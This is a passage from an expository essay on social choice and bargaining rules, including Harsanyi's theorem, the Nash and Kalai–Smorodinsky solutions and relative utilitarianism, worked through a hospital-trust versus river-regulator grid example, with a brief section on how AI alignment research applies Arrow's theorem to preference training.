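| Utilitarian | (0.95, 0.60) | (0.25, 0.90) |
| Egalitarian | (0.49, 0.84) | about (0.79, 0.71) |
| Nash | (0.65, 0.80) | (0.65, 0.80) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | about (0.676, 0.783) | about (0.676, 0.783) |

The utilitarian choice changes from C, the trust's favourite, to A, the regulator's favourite. The new sums are 4.75 for A, 4.65 for B and 3.95 for C. Multiplying by a number below 1.5 would have kept C as the choice, and a number between 1.5 and 4 would have made it B, so changing the regulator's unit alone can make any of the three policies win.

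The egalitarian outcome moves the other way. The trust's gain must now be five times the regulator's, so the trust gains about 0.54 and the regulator about 0.11, whereas each gained 0.24 before. A party that inflates its scale therefore does better under the utilitarian rule and worse under the egalitarian one.

The Nash rule passes because the factor of five multiplies every product of gains, which doesn't change their order. B's product rises from 0.08 to 0.40, and the products for A and C stay at zero. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also passes because it divides each gain by the party's largest possible gain, which cancels the factor of five.

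The regulator's and the trust's utilities both run from 0 to 1 only because of how the parties encoded their requirements. The regulator might object that nobody would multiply a probability by five, but the shared range doesn't show that the two utilities are comparable. Adding them assumes that a year without a breach matters exactly as much to the regulator as an uninterrupted year matters to the trust. That assumption may be fair, but no verifier can prove it, and the parties should make it openly if they make it.

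Arrow held that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning", a view he shared with many economists of his time (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*). Sen disagreed, and argued that a planner may be justified in using comparable measures of welfare alongside rankings. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, traces Arrow's independence condition to the influence of logical positivism, a philosophy that counted only verifiable statements as meaningful, and argues that it did welfare economics great harm.

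*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) retells Pearce's example of five kindergarten children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five children prefer x, and if we may consider only their preferences between x and y, we can't distinguish this case from one in which the fifth child merely loses a toy.

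Peitler and Schlag then add unavailable options, in each of which one of the other four children would die. An extra toy matters very little compared with those outcomes. This shows how strong each child's preferences are without anyone choosing a common unit, but only by using options that Arrow's independence condition excludes. It also still compares the children in a way, because it treats the distance from a child's worst option to their best as equally important for every child.

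### What the bargaining rules give up

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules pass the scale test, and neither has a dictator. This is possible partly because a bargaining rule only has to return an outcome for a single problem, with its own feasible set and baseline. Arrow wanted one social ranking of all the options that society could use to choose from whatever options were available.

Still, they break Arrow's independence, and the Nash rule does so because its ranking depends on the baseline. An even lottery between B and C gives (0.80, 0.70). At the present baseline of (0.25, 0.60), the product of gains is 0.080 for B and 0.055 for the lottery. If the trust already had better generators, and its baseline chance of an uninterrupted year were 0.60 instead of 0.25, the product would be 0.010 for B and 0.020 for the lottery. The order reverses even though neither option has changed and, in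 both cases, the trust prefers the lottery and the regulator prefers B.

If the baseline is fixed, the Nash rule does rank the outcomes that benefit both parties. Baccelli explains that when each party's utility has a fixed zero and only positive values, a product of utilities can satisfy Arrow's conditions whatever unit each party chooses. Using the baseline as that zero turns the utilities into gains. Escaping the theorem therefore depends on everyone accepting the same baseline, so the trust has good reason to argue about it.

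Economists also use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a different condition, contraction independence, which Nash used in deriving his rule. Arrow's condition concerns changes in the parties' preferences about options other than the two being compared. Contraction independence requires that, if preferences stay the same, removing unchosen options from the menu doesn't change the choice. Any rule that picks the highest-ranked available option from a fixed ranking satisfies it.

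The Nash rule breaks Arrow's condition but satisfies contraction independence. In the grid, neither the Nash rule nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule uses policy A. If A fails a late check and the designers withdraw it, the Nash rule still picks B, as contraction independence requires. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome moves from about (0.676, 0.783) to (0.74, 0.74). Without A, the regulator's largest possible gain falls from 0.30 to 0.20, so any given gain is a larger fraction of that maximum and the rule gives the regulator less. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule therefore has no fixed ranking, even when the baseline stays the same.

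Lotteries create a further drawback. Suppose B had failed verification and only A and C remained. Both bargaining rules would choose an even coin toss between them, with gains of 0.35 and 0.15. The Nash product is 0.0525 for the toss and zero for either policy alone. An arbitrator who ranked outcomes by expected utility could never prefer a toss to both of its possible results, because its score would be the average of their scores. Peitler and Schlag use a similar case to prove that neither rule always picks the top of an expected-utility ranking.

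Mongin's analysis helps explain why this drawback is hard to avoid. If the social ranking depends only on the parties' utilities for the prospects being ranked, and it ranks lotteries as expected-utility theory requires, then it in effect treats the parties' units of utility as comparable. Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism starts from a closely related result. Peitler and Schlag keep expected utility and let the parties' utility scales depend on context, which leads them to relative utilitarian rules.

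How much this matters depends on whether the parties can bind themselves. Applying either rule again after the draw would call for another draw. Parties who sign the agreement beforehand and keep the result for a year can live with that. If they renegotiate every month, the loser can always use the rule itself to justify another draw.

### How AI alignment research uses the theorem

AI researchers have encountered these questions mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. People choose the answer they prefer from each pair a language model produces, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. When people disagree, training combines their preferences even if nobody has chosen a rule for doing so.

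*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) states Arrow's theorem and concludes only that, when the input consists of rankings, a rule must weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. Many methods do this, and in the paper's example with 23 voters, three well-known ones rank the same three options in three different orders. The practical difficulty is therefore choosing among several defensible methods.

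Mishra (2023) applied Arrow's theorem to training on human preferences. This application doesn't prove that nobody can fairly align an AI system with many people's preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, note that the standard training objective, at its optimum, is known to rank answers as the Borda count does. The theorem doesn't rule out the Borda count, which violates Arrow's independence condition. It also allows rules that use comparable utilities or a baseline.

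Arrow's conditions are still useful one at a time, as tests. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* treats a deployed AI system as a voting rule and proposes judging its behaviour by such conditions. Hollender and Kraiczy concentrate on the Pareto condition, treating written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as voters. They show that a reward model can give the lower score to the answer that every principle prefers. This can happen when the two answers are nearly identical. Misordering them then adds almost nothing to the training error, so training can put them in the wrong order if that improves the fit to comparisons on which the principles disagree.

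Earlier work found this failure in linear reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can persist in polynomial models of any fixed degree and in some small neural networks. For linear models, they can remove it under idealised assumptions, including that the training comparisons are of equal length and spread evenly in all directions. The voters all agree on the pair in question, so conflict between them doesn't justify the failure. The grid's designers can avoid it by applying their rule directly to the table of verified chances, where anyone can check whether another policy would be better for every party.

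## Adding up utilities: the utilitarian rule

In the grid example, the utilitarian rule picks C, whose utilities add up to 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55, compared with 1.45 for B and 1.15 for A. The river regulator, which gains nothing from C, may reasonably ask why the utilities should be added. The best-known answer comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who showed in 1955 that adding utilities follows from assumptions that don't themselves involve sums.

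### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose an arbitrator has to rank all the policies and lotteries on the parties' behalf. The theorem, as Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, presents it, has three assumptions:

- Each party's ranking of lotteries obeys expected-utility theory.
- The arbitrator's ranking obeys it too.
- If every party finds X at least as good as Y, the arbitrator ranks X at least as high as Y, and strictly higher if some party strictly prefers X.

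It follows that the arbitrator ranks prospects by a weighted sum, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, with positive weights.

The two-party diagram shows why. The arbitrator must be indifferent between prospects that give both parties the same utilities, so only a prospect's position in the diagram matters. If the arbitrator considers two points equally good, any lottery between them is equally good too, because its score is the average of theirs. Equally good points therefore lie on straight lines. These lines are parallel, because mixing two equally good points with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, keeps them equally good and moves the segment between them without changing its slope. Parallel straight lines are the contours of a weighted sum. They slope downwards because the arbitrator can't be indifferent when one party gains and nobody loses.

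*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives an argument that also applies to the grid. A year can end with both requirements met, neither met, only the supply requirement met or only the river requirement met. Suppose one coin toss decides between "both" and "neither", and another decides between "supply only" and "river only". Each party has an even chance of success in either toss, so both parties are indifferent between the tosses, and the arbitrator must be too. If "neither" scores 0, the score for "both" must therefore equal the sum of the scores for "supply only" and "river only".

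An arbitrator who dislikes seeing one party win while the other loses would prefer the first toss. Greaves's third assumption rules out this preference, and Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the assumption. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's original proof relied on an unstated assumption that individual outcomes can occur in any combination. Later proofs don't need this assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique.

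The theorem does not determine the weights. If the arbitrator judges B and C equally good, the regulator's weight must be 1.5 times the trust's, because moving from C to B costs the trust 0.30 and gives the regulator 0.20. That one judgement settles every other comparison, but the theorem does not justify it. Other weights also satisfy the assumptions and, like a change of unit, can make any of the three policies win. The total of 1.55 for C depends on the further assumption of equal weights, which Harsanyi defended separately by imagining a choice behind a veil of ignorance.

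*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that, when lotteries are available, every Pareto-optimal policy for a machine with two owners maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. The owners therefore still have to bargain over the weights. If they hold different beliefs, keeping the agreed weights fixed may not be Pareto-optimal. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) shows that a Pareto-optimal policy must then shift weight over time towards the owner whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

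### Does the total measure welfare?

Harsanyi offered the theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the theorem's utilities describe choices between lotteries, and that Harsanyi had not shown they measure well-being.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap by supposing that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. The sum of two people's utilities is then about 4.47 if each has five units of well-being, and about 3.16 if one has ten and the other none. Total well-being is ten in both cases, so a utilitarian would be indifferent, but an arbitrator who maximises the sum of utilities would choose the equal split. An arbitrator could therefore accept all of Harsanyi's assumptions and still give priority to people who are worse off.

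Harsanyi replied that if a weighted sum of these utilities decides every policy, refusing to call them welfare is a "camouflage operation". Greaves thinks this misses Sen's point, but defends Harsanyi by arguing that, before expected-utility theory, people could say which of two lives went better but had no settled meaning for the claim that one improvement was twice as large as another. On this view, there was no definite quantity for Harsanyi's utilities to misrepresent, and he was free to supply one. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) grants that one defence of Harsanyi rests on a feature of expected-utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but finds that defence normatively inadequate.

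This dispute mostly doesn't affect the grid, because its requirements are yes/no and a curve like the square root needs more than two levels. Sen's objection applies fully to graded requirements, such as the river's peak temperature. For both kinds of requirement, the parties still have to compare the trust's step from failure to success with the regulator's, and Greaves accepts that the theorem supports at most a weighted total.

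### Why sums pick corners

With equal weights, the utilitarian rule picks C. From A to B, the trust gains 0.04 for every 0.01 the regulator gives up. From B to C, the trust gains 0.015 for every 0.01, and because this rate is constant, the total keeps rising until C.

Maximizing a weighted sum can select a point partway along an edge if the edge curves, so that each further concession gains less than the one before. But if the options are a finite list of verified policies and lotteries between them, the edges are always straight. The rule then picks a corner, unless the weights exactly match the slope of an edge, in which case every point on that edge ties.

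As a result, the regulator's chance jumps from 0.60 to 0.80 when its weight passes 1.5 times the trust's. A loose proof can cause the same jump. If the verifier could guarantee the trust only 0.84 under C, the total for C would fall to 1.44 and B would win even with equal weights. Critch points out that weights can't direct a machine to a particular point in the middle of a straight edge, and suggests altering the utilities slightly so that the edge curves.

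The sum also leaves out the baseline. Suppose a fourth policy gave the trust 1.00 and the regulator 0.56. Its total of 1.56 would be higher than C's, but the regulator would be worse off than it is today and would refuse to sign. Excluding any outcome below the baseline would make C the highest-scoring option again, but the regulator would then have no positive reason to agree.

### Looking for a common unit

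If the trust could pay the regulator, choosing the largest total would be easier to defend, because the winner could compensate the loser. Economists often reason this way when they add up consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. Peitler and Schlag give the example of a monopolist who charges students $20 and adults $35. The students' surplus is $10,000 and the adults' is $61,250. A single price of $30 would change these to $2,500 and $80,000, raising the total by $11,250. But the students lose unless the adults actually compensate them, which seldom happens.

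Money is also only one possible unit, and Peitler and Schlag prove that choosing a different good as the unit can reverse the ranking. Suppose party A values a megawatt-hour of electricity at £300 and party B values it at £50. Policy 1 would give A one megawatt-hour, and policy 2 would give B £200. Policy 1 is better by 300 to 200 when gains are measured in pounds, but policy 2 is better by 4 to 1 when they are measured in megawatt-hours, because £200 is worth four megawatt-hours to B.

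Gustafsson and Kowalczyk review several ways to measure well-being without lotteries. Health economists sometimes ask how many people would need to receive a smaller benefit to match a larger benefit to one person, but this method already assumes that benefits to different people add up. Another approach counts the smallest differences in pleasure that someone can notice. If these differences count equally for everyone, a more sensitive person gains more from the same rise in income. Neither method suits a hospital trust or a regulator, since institutions feel no pleasure and the people they serve have many different interests.

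The parties could instead negotiate an exchange rate directly by asking how bad a river breach is compared with an interrupted supply. They wouldn't need to agree on an exact rate, because the policy jumps between corners as the rate changes, and every rate between 1.5 and 4 selects B. If the trust thinks a breach is 1.6 times as bad and the regulator thinks it is 3.5 times as bad, both rates lead to the same policy. If only one of their rates fell in that range, arguing about the rate would amount to arguing about which policy to choose.

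### Relative utilitarianism

Parties that can't agree on a rate might accept a convention instead. The relative utilitarian rule rescales each party's utility so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1, then adds the rescaled utilities. For bargaining, Peitler and Schlag count only outcomes that leave nobody below the baseline, so 0 is the baseline and 1 is the party's best feasible outcome. On the grid, B gives the trust 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57, and the regulator 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67, for a total of about 1.24. A and C each give one party 1 and the other 0, so each has a total of 1.

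The result depends on the range that the parties choose as their reference:

| Trust's range | Regulator's range | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.95 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.00 | B |
| 0.25 to 0.95 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.40 | C |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1.15 | 1.45 | 1.55 | C |

The middle row shows the result if the rule counts an added policy that gives the regulator only 0.40. Nobody would choose that policy, but it stretches the regulator's range, so each 0.10 for the regulator counts for less and C overtakes B. The trust could exploit this by proposing policies that are terrible for the river. Leaving out every policy below the baseline prevents this, although a baseline of 0.40 for the regulator would stretch the range in the same way. The last row uses the full range of possible chances, from 0 to 1, which turns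 the relative rule back into the plain sum.

Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of the rule by relaxing Arrow's framework. They ask for a social ranking that obeys expected-utility theory, respects unanimous preferences and treats the parties equally. They also consider two limits on the information the ranking can use. Their version of Arrow's independence condition forbids using preferences about unavailable policies, and menu independence requires the ranking of two policies to stay the same when other policies join or leave the menu. No rule satisfies all these conditions, but slightly weakening either limit leaves exactly one rule.

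Their weaker form of menu independence applies only when the removed policy is comparable to the rest, meaning that each party considers it exactly as good as some lottery over the remaining policies. B is comparable to A and C. The trust is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 4/7 chance of C and a 3/7 chance of A, and the regulator is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 2/3 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of C. Removing B therefore can't change how A ranks against C. Removing A can change how other policies rank, because no other policy gives the regulator 0.90. The menu affects the ranking only through each party's highest and lowest utilities, and the resulting rule adds up utilities scaled to that range.

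Weakening Arrow's independence axiom in a parallel way gives a sum of utilities scaled over all possible alternatives, whether or not they are available. Dhillon and Mertens had already derived this version in 1999 from weaker but more technical assumptions. In the pricing example, each group's possible outcomes range from no surplus to its surplus when the price equals cost. Moving to a single price lowers the students' score from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' score from 0.25 to about 0.33. If the groups are equally large, separate prices rank higher under the relative rule, which reverses the ranking by total dollars.

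Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu version for bargaining, where fairness concerns how the parties divide what they can achieve together. They prefer the other version for policymakers who face a series of decisions, because its ranking stays the same when options are added or removed. A safe-AI programme could face both situations, bargaining once over the system and then revising the policy as the verifier approves new ones. Peitler and Schlag also warn that a planner who can tailor the context to each case can justify almost any choice, so the parties should fix the reference range before anyone calculates the totals.

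### When a lottery beats both its prizes

If B had failed verification, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would both rank an even coin toss between A and C above either one alone, which violates expected-utility theory. The relative utilitarian rule avoids this conflict because A, C and every lottery between them have a total of 1, so it ranks them equally.

The conflict comes from the theory's independence axiom, which applies to a single ranking of lotteries and is different from Arrow's independence condition. Under this axiom, if X is better than Y, then a half chance of X is better than a half chance of Y whenever the other half of both lotteries is the same. The toss and C share a half chance of C, so the toss can be better than C only if A is better than C. Likewise, the toss can be better than A only if C is better than A, so it can't be better than both. Peitler and Schlag conclude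 that an arbitrator should use the relative utilitarian rule instead of the two bargaining rules.

But someone might have a good reason to prefer the toss, as Diamond (1967) argued against Harsanyi in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. If two people have equal claims to one indivisible good, it makes no difference which of them gets it. Yet many people think it better to toss a coin than to hand the good to one of them, because the toss gives both a fair chance. An arbitrator who obeys the independence axiom must consider the toss no better, since exactly one person ends up with the good either way.

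Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, mention a further reason for drawing lots. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers off an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial held that the crew should have chosen the victims by lot, partly because no other method guards against partiality. Designers who simply picked A could likewise be accused of favouring the regulator.

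A common reply to Diamond is that the loser can always demand another toss. Epstein and Segal answer that the claims are no longer equal once both people have had their chance. In one of their examples, two people share an indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. The welfare function multiplies the two people's expected utilities. It is highest, at 49, when they toss for the health and split the money, which gives each person an expected utility of 7.

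If society recalculates the product after the toss, it will break the plan and give the loser all the money, since 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. It can avoid this by continuing to judge the whole plan as it stood before the toss, including the result that didn't happen. Judged that way, moving the money would give expected utilities of 6 and 7.5, with a product of only 45. The same reasoning applies to A and C. Tossing again whenever the first toss picks A would raise the chance of C to 0.75 and cut the Nash product from 0.0525 to about 0.039. Parties who keep judging from before the first toss therefore have no reason to toss again.

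Epstein and Segal replace the independence axiom with two weaker assumptions. The first is that if people disagree about two options that society considers equally good, an even toss between them is better than either. The second is that swapping the two options' chances in any lottery between them makes no difference. Together with their other assumptions, these lead to a welfare function built from the parties' utilities, their squares and their products in pairs. The Nash product for two parties has this form when both gains are positive, but the product for three parties does not, because it multiplies three gains. The two-party Nash rule can therefore be coherently defended against the charge of irrationality, but its ranking then depends on chances the parties have already had.

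Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, tries to keep both Harsanyi's sum and the fair toss by treating the procedure as part of the outcome. A mother with one ticket to Disney World could toss a coin in front of her two children, or toss it in private and announce the winner. Each child has the same chance either way, but the children can see that the open toss is fair. If they care about that, their utilities will be higher under the open toss, and so will the sum. On the grid, the trust and the regulator care only about whether their requirements hold, so this solution would need a new encoding in which they also value a fair procedure. The parties would then have to decide how much failure risk to accept in exchange for a fair draw.

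## Maximising the product of gains: the Nash rule

The utilitarian rule needs an exchange rate between the trust's success and the regulator's, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't provide one. A few years earlier, Nash had found a rule that doesn't need one. It picks the outcome with the largest product of gains over the baseline. Nash listed properties that a bargain between two rational parties should have, and proved that only this rule has them all.

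### Four axioms and a proof

The properties, or axioms, are these:

- Pareto-optimality: the rule never picks an outcome if another feasible one is better for both parties.
- Symmetry: if the feasible gains look the same after the parties swap places, both parties gain equally.
- Rescaling invariance: a new zero or unit for one party's utility doesn't change the choice.
- Contraction independence: removing options that the rule didn't choose doesn't change the choice.

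Nash built rescaling invariance into his definition of utility and stated the other three as assumptions. He used symmetry to express the idea that the parties bargain equally well.

On the grid, policy B gives gains of 0.40 and 0.20, so its product is 0.08. Mixing in policy C with probability q changes the product to 0.08 − 0.02q − 0.06q², and mixing in policy A with probability p changes it to 0.08 − 0.04p − 0.04p². Both products fall as q or p rises from zero, so no lottery does better than B.

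The proof that the axioms force this choice has four steps.

1. Divide the trust's gains by 0.40 and the regulator's by 0.20. The baseline is now at (0, 0), A at (0, 1.5), B at (1, 1) and C at (1.75, 0). By rescaling invariance, the rule must still pick the same policy as before.
2. Draw the line on which the two gains add up to 2. It passes through B, and no feasible point lies beyond it. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small chance and otherwise picked B would have a product above 1, but 1 is the largest feasible product.
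3. Imagine a larger problem in which every pair of non-negative gains adding up to 2 or less is feasible. This set looks the same when the parties swap places, so symmetry requires equal gains, and Pareto-optimality makes them (1, 1).
4. Now remove everything the grid can't deliver. The point (1, 1) survives, so by contraction independence the rule still picks it. Undoing the rescaling gives B.

The same steps work for any convex, compact feasible set in which both parties can gain. Convexity ensures that only one point has the largest product of gains.

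*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) showed that individual rationality can replace Pareto-optimality as an axiom. Here, individual rationality means that each party must gain something over the baseline. Suppose a rule wasted half the benefit of B and picked gains of (0.20, 0.10). If both parties' utilities are rescaled so that every gain is halved, the new feasible set lies inside the original and still contains (0.20, 0.10), so contraction independence requires the rule to pick that point again. But rescaling invariance requires it to pick half its earlier choice, (0.10, 0.05). A rule can't do both, so no rule that satisfies these axioms can waste any of the available benefit.

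### Percentages, logarithms and weights

Because the Nash rule maximises the product of the gains, it accepts a small change if one party's gain rises by a larger percentage than the other's falls. Moving one hundredth of the way from B to C adds 0.003 to the trust's gain of 0.40, a rise of 0.75%, and takes 0.002 from the regulator's gain of 0.20, a fall of 1%, so the rule rejects the move. Moving the same distance towards A raises the regulator's gain by 0.5% and cuts the trust's by 1%, so the rule rejects that too.

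Nash's example involves two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap small possessions but have no money. In the best swap, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each in arbitrary units of his own utility. If Bill also handed over his box, his gain would fall to 8 and Jack's would rise to 6. The product would drop from 60 to 48, because Jack's 20% rise doesn't make up for Bill's 33% fall. This comparison uses only proportional changes, so it doesn't require deciding whether Bill's 12 is more than Jack's 5.

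Logarithms turn products into sums, so the rule can equally maximise

log(u₁ − d₁) + log(u₂ − d₂).

Changing the unit of a party's utility adds the same constant to every outcome's score, so the ranking stays the same. The rule averages each party's gain over any lottery before taking the logarithm. It can therefore rank a coin toss between two outcomes above both of them, which conflicts with expected-utility theory.

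If the parties shouldn't count equally, each can have a weight. The weights multiply the logarithms and so become exponents in the product: (u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂. B remains the choice as long as the trust's weight is between a half and four thirds of the regulator's. Outside that range, the outcome moves gradually along the edge, whereas the weighted utilitarian rule jumps to the next corner. With a weight of 2 for the trust and 1 for the regulator, for example, the Nash rule picks B with chance 7/9 and C with chance 2/9, which gives about (0.717, 0.756).

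Only the symmetry axiom requires equal weights. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) shows that without symmetry, a version of the other axioms together with continuity is satisfied by all the weighted rules and no others. Designers who think a hospital serving a million people should count for more than a small river authority can therefore drop symmetry and keep the rest of Nash's argument, but that argument doesn't determine how much more the hospital should count.

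### Haggling that leads to the same place

Nash's axioms describe an agreement but not how the parties reach it. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled the bargaining process. Two parties take turns proposing how to split a pie, and each rejection delays agreement by a round. Neither can commit to a final offer, so a threat matters only if the party making it would want to carry it out.

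Suppose that a benefit one round from now is worth δ times as much as the same benefit today, and that whoever proposes keeps a share s. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round, which is worth δs today. The proposer therefore offers δs and keeps the rest, so s = 1 − δs, which gives s = 1/(1 + δ). The advantage of going first shrinks as the parties become more patient, that is, as δ rises. Garrido-Merchán calculates that the proposer keeps two thirds when δ is 0.5, about 0.526 when it is 0.9 and about 0.5025 when it is 0.99.

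Many rules could produce an even split of a pie, but *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that, in general, the result of alternating offers approaches the Nash outcome as the time between offers shrinks. This holds whether the parties settle because they dislike delay or because talks might break down.

The grid example shows why the product appears. Suppose each rejection carries a 10% chance that talks collapse and the grid keeps running as it does today. Each party will then accept as little as 90% of the gain it would get from its own proposal, so the other offers exactly that. The trust proposes about (0.674, 0.784), and the regulator proposes about (0.631, 0.805). Each party's gain is 10% smaller under the other's proposal, so the two proposals have the same product of gains, about 0.078. With a 1% chance of collapse,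 the proposals move to about (0.652, 0.798) and (0.648, 0.800). As the chance shrinks further, they get closer together and still have equal products, so they must converge on the point on the Pareto-optimal edge with the largest product, which is B.

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, survey what happens when the parties differ. If the parties' main incentive to agree is to avoid delay, each party's exponent is one divided by the rate at which it discounts the future, so a party half as impatient as the other gets twice the weight. If their main incentive is to avoid a breakdown of talks, the exponents approach equality. This difference is a problem for the grid, because a hospital whose patients are at risk in every power cut has good reason to be impatient, and real haggling would give it less weight for that. The survey says that its theory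 has only peripheral relevance to what a just agreement would be. Choosing equal exponents is a decision about fairness that the designers can't derive from Rubinstein's model.

The same survey describes an older account of concessions, published by the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen in 1930. Each party compares what it would gain if the other gave way with what it would lose if talks failed, and the party with the lower ratio of gain to loss concedes. Suppose the regulator proposes B and the trust proposes an even lottery between B and C, which gives the trust a gain of 0.55 and the regulator a gain of 0.10. The trust would gain another 0.15 over B if the regulator gave way and lose the 0.40 that B offers if talks failed, so its ratio is 0.375. The regulator has 0.10 to gain and 0.10 to lose, so its ratio is 1 and the trust concedes. The party that concedes is always the one whose proposal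 has the smaller product of gains.

Rubinstein's result can fail if the bargaining procedure changes slightly. If each round reduces each party's benefit by a fixed amount instead of a fraction, the party that loses less per round gets everything, or nearly everything. When three parties take turns and δ is at least one half, any division can be an equilibrium unless the parties ignore past offers. The model therefore supports the Nash rule well on the two-party grid, but much less once a consumer group joins the talks.

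### Should options that nobody chose matter?

Contraction independence is the axiom critics attack most. Nash defended it by imagining two people who agree that a certain bargain would be fair. They should then be willing to promise not to pursue some of the other bargains, because the fair one is still available. The promise shrinks the feasible set but should not change their choice.

The defence is weaker when the removed options all favoured one side. Suppose A fails its late check, as in the earlier example, and the Nash rule keeps B. B now gives the regulator the highest chance it can get, 0.80, while the trust gets 0.40 out of a possible gain of 0.70. The trust might ask what the economist William Thomson, whom Nakada and Nakamura quote, asked about a party that loses options in this way: "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?"

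A safe-AI programme still has a practical reason to keep the axiom, because its set of available policies depends on what the designers submitted and the verifier managed to prove. Under the Nash rule, a party can't improve its position by submitting extreme policies that nobody will choose, and losing one such policy late in the process doesn't change the outcome. The drawback is that the rule ignores how much each party could have hoped for, and it can leave a party worse off when the feasible set grows in that party's favour, as the next section discusses.

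Nakada and Nakamura look for a middle course. They allow a rule to return several acceptable outcomes, and they don't assume that the feasible set is convex. In this setting, the counterpart of Nash's axiom has two parts. The first, which Thomson objects to, requires that an outcome chosen from a feasible set is also chosen from any feasible subset that contains it. The second requires that if the feasible set grows and one of the originally chosen outcomes is still chosen, then all of them are.

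They object to the second half of the axiom with an example. An equal outcome E and an unequal outcome U with a higher total are both acceptable because nobody can say which is better. Then E′ becomes available, which is better than E for everyone but still has a lower total than U. The sensible response is to accept U and E′ and drop E, but the axiom forbids dropping E while U is still acceptable.

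Nakada and Nakamura replace the second half with two weaker requirements. An outcome chosen from each of two menus must be chosen when the menus are combined, and if every outcome chosen from an enlarged menu was already in the smaller one, everything chosen from the smaller menu must still be chosen. Combined with the first half, and with efficiency, rescaling invariance and continuity, these requirements lead to what they call coarse Nash solutions. Such a rule defines which combinations of changes in the logarithms of the parties' gains count as an improvement. An outcome is acceptable if no feasible alternative improves on it. The definition must include every change that benefits all parties, exclude every change that benefits none, and count two improvements in a row as an improvement.

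Some coarse rules accept only the outcomes of one weighted Nash rule, and the loosest accepts every outcome that can't be improved for all parties at once. Two kinds between these extremes would suit the grid:

- Several sets of weights. If the parties can't agree whether the trust should have the same weight as the regulator or twice as much, an alternative replaces an outcome only if it is better under both. The acceptable outcomes then run from B to the lottery with a 2/9 chance of C, so the trust's chance is between 0.65 and about 0.717.
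- A margin. An alternative replaces an outcome only if everyone prefers it or its product is more than, say, 5% higher. The trust's chance can then be anything from about 0.615 to about 0.691, as long as no other outcome is better for both parties.

The range with the 5% margin includes the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. Since the verifier's bounds may be off by a few per cent, the data may not justify firmly preferring one rule to the other here. If the rule treats the parties equally, its acceptable set always contains the ordinary Nash outcome. The designers can use the set to see which disagreements are worth having, but they still need some way to pick from it.

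### The price of caution

When outcomes come in degrees, the Nash rule gives less to a risk-averse party. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two parties divide a pie of size 1. The risk-neutral party's utility equals its share, x. The risk-averse party's utility is the square root of its share, √(1 − x), so each extra slice adds less utility than the last. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

At an even split, moving a hundredth of the pie to the risk-neutral side raises its utility by 2% and lowers the other side's by only about 1%, so the product of gains rises. Further transfers raise the product until both percentages are about 1.5%, at x = 2/3. The risk-averse side therefore gets a third of the pie, whereas two risk-neutral people would get half each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also favours the risk-neutral side, giving it about 0.618 of the pie.

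This looks perverse as a rule for sharing out safety. It is plausible as a prediction, because someone who fears ending up with nothing will settle for less. For example, a trust might count an outage covered by its generators as nearly as good as no outage, with utility 0.97, because it would accept that outcome over any gamble with more than a 3% chance of disaster. If disaster is its baseline, a deal that guarantees its generators will cover any outage gives it 97% of its possible gain. Further concessions can raise that gain by only about 3%, so the rule will usually favour the regulator after that. A bolder trust with the same patients would give covered outages a lower utility and might get more, so each party has a reason to appear less cautious than it is.

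The yes/no requirements in the grid example avoid this, because a utility scale with only two levels can't be curved. The problem returns when a party scores temperature margins, outages of different severity, or partial success on several requirements. The designers should then check how much the outcome changes when the middle values move within the range the party finds plausible.

### Where the baseline sits

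The Nash rule measures gains from the baseline, so its choice depends on the baseline. The table shows the Nash outcome for four baselines, with the trust's chance first.

| Baseline | Nash outcome |
|---|---|
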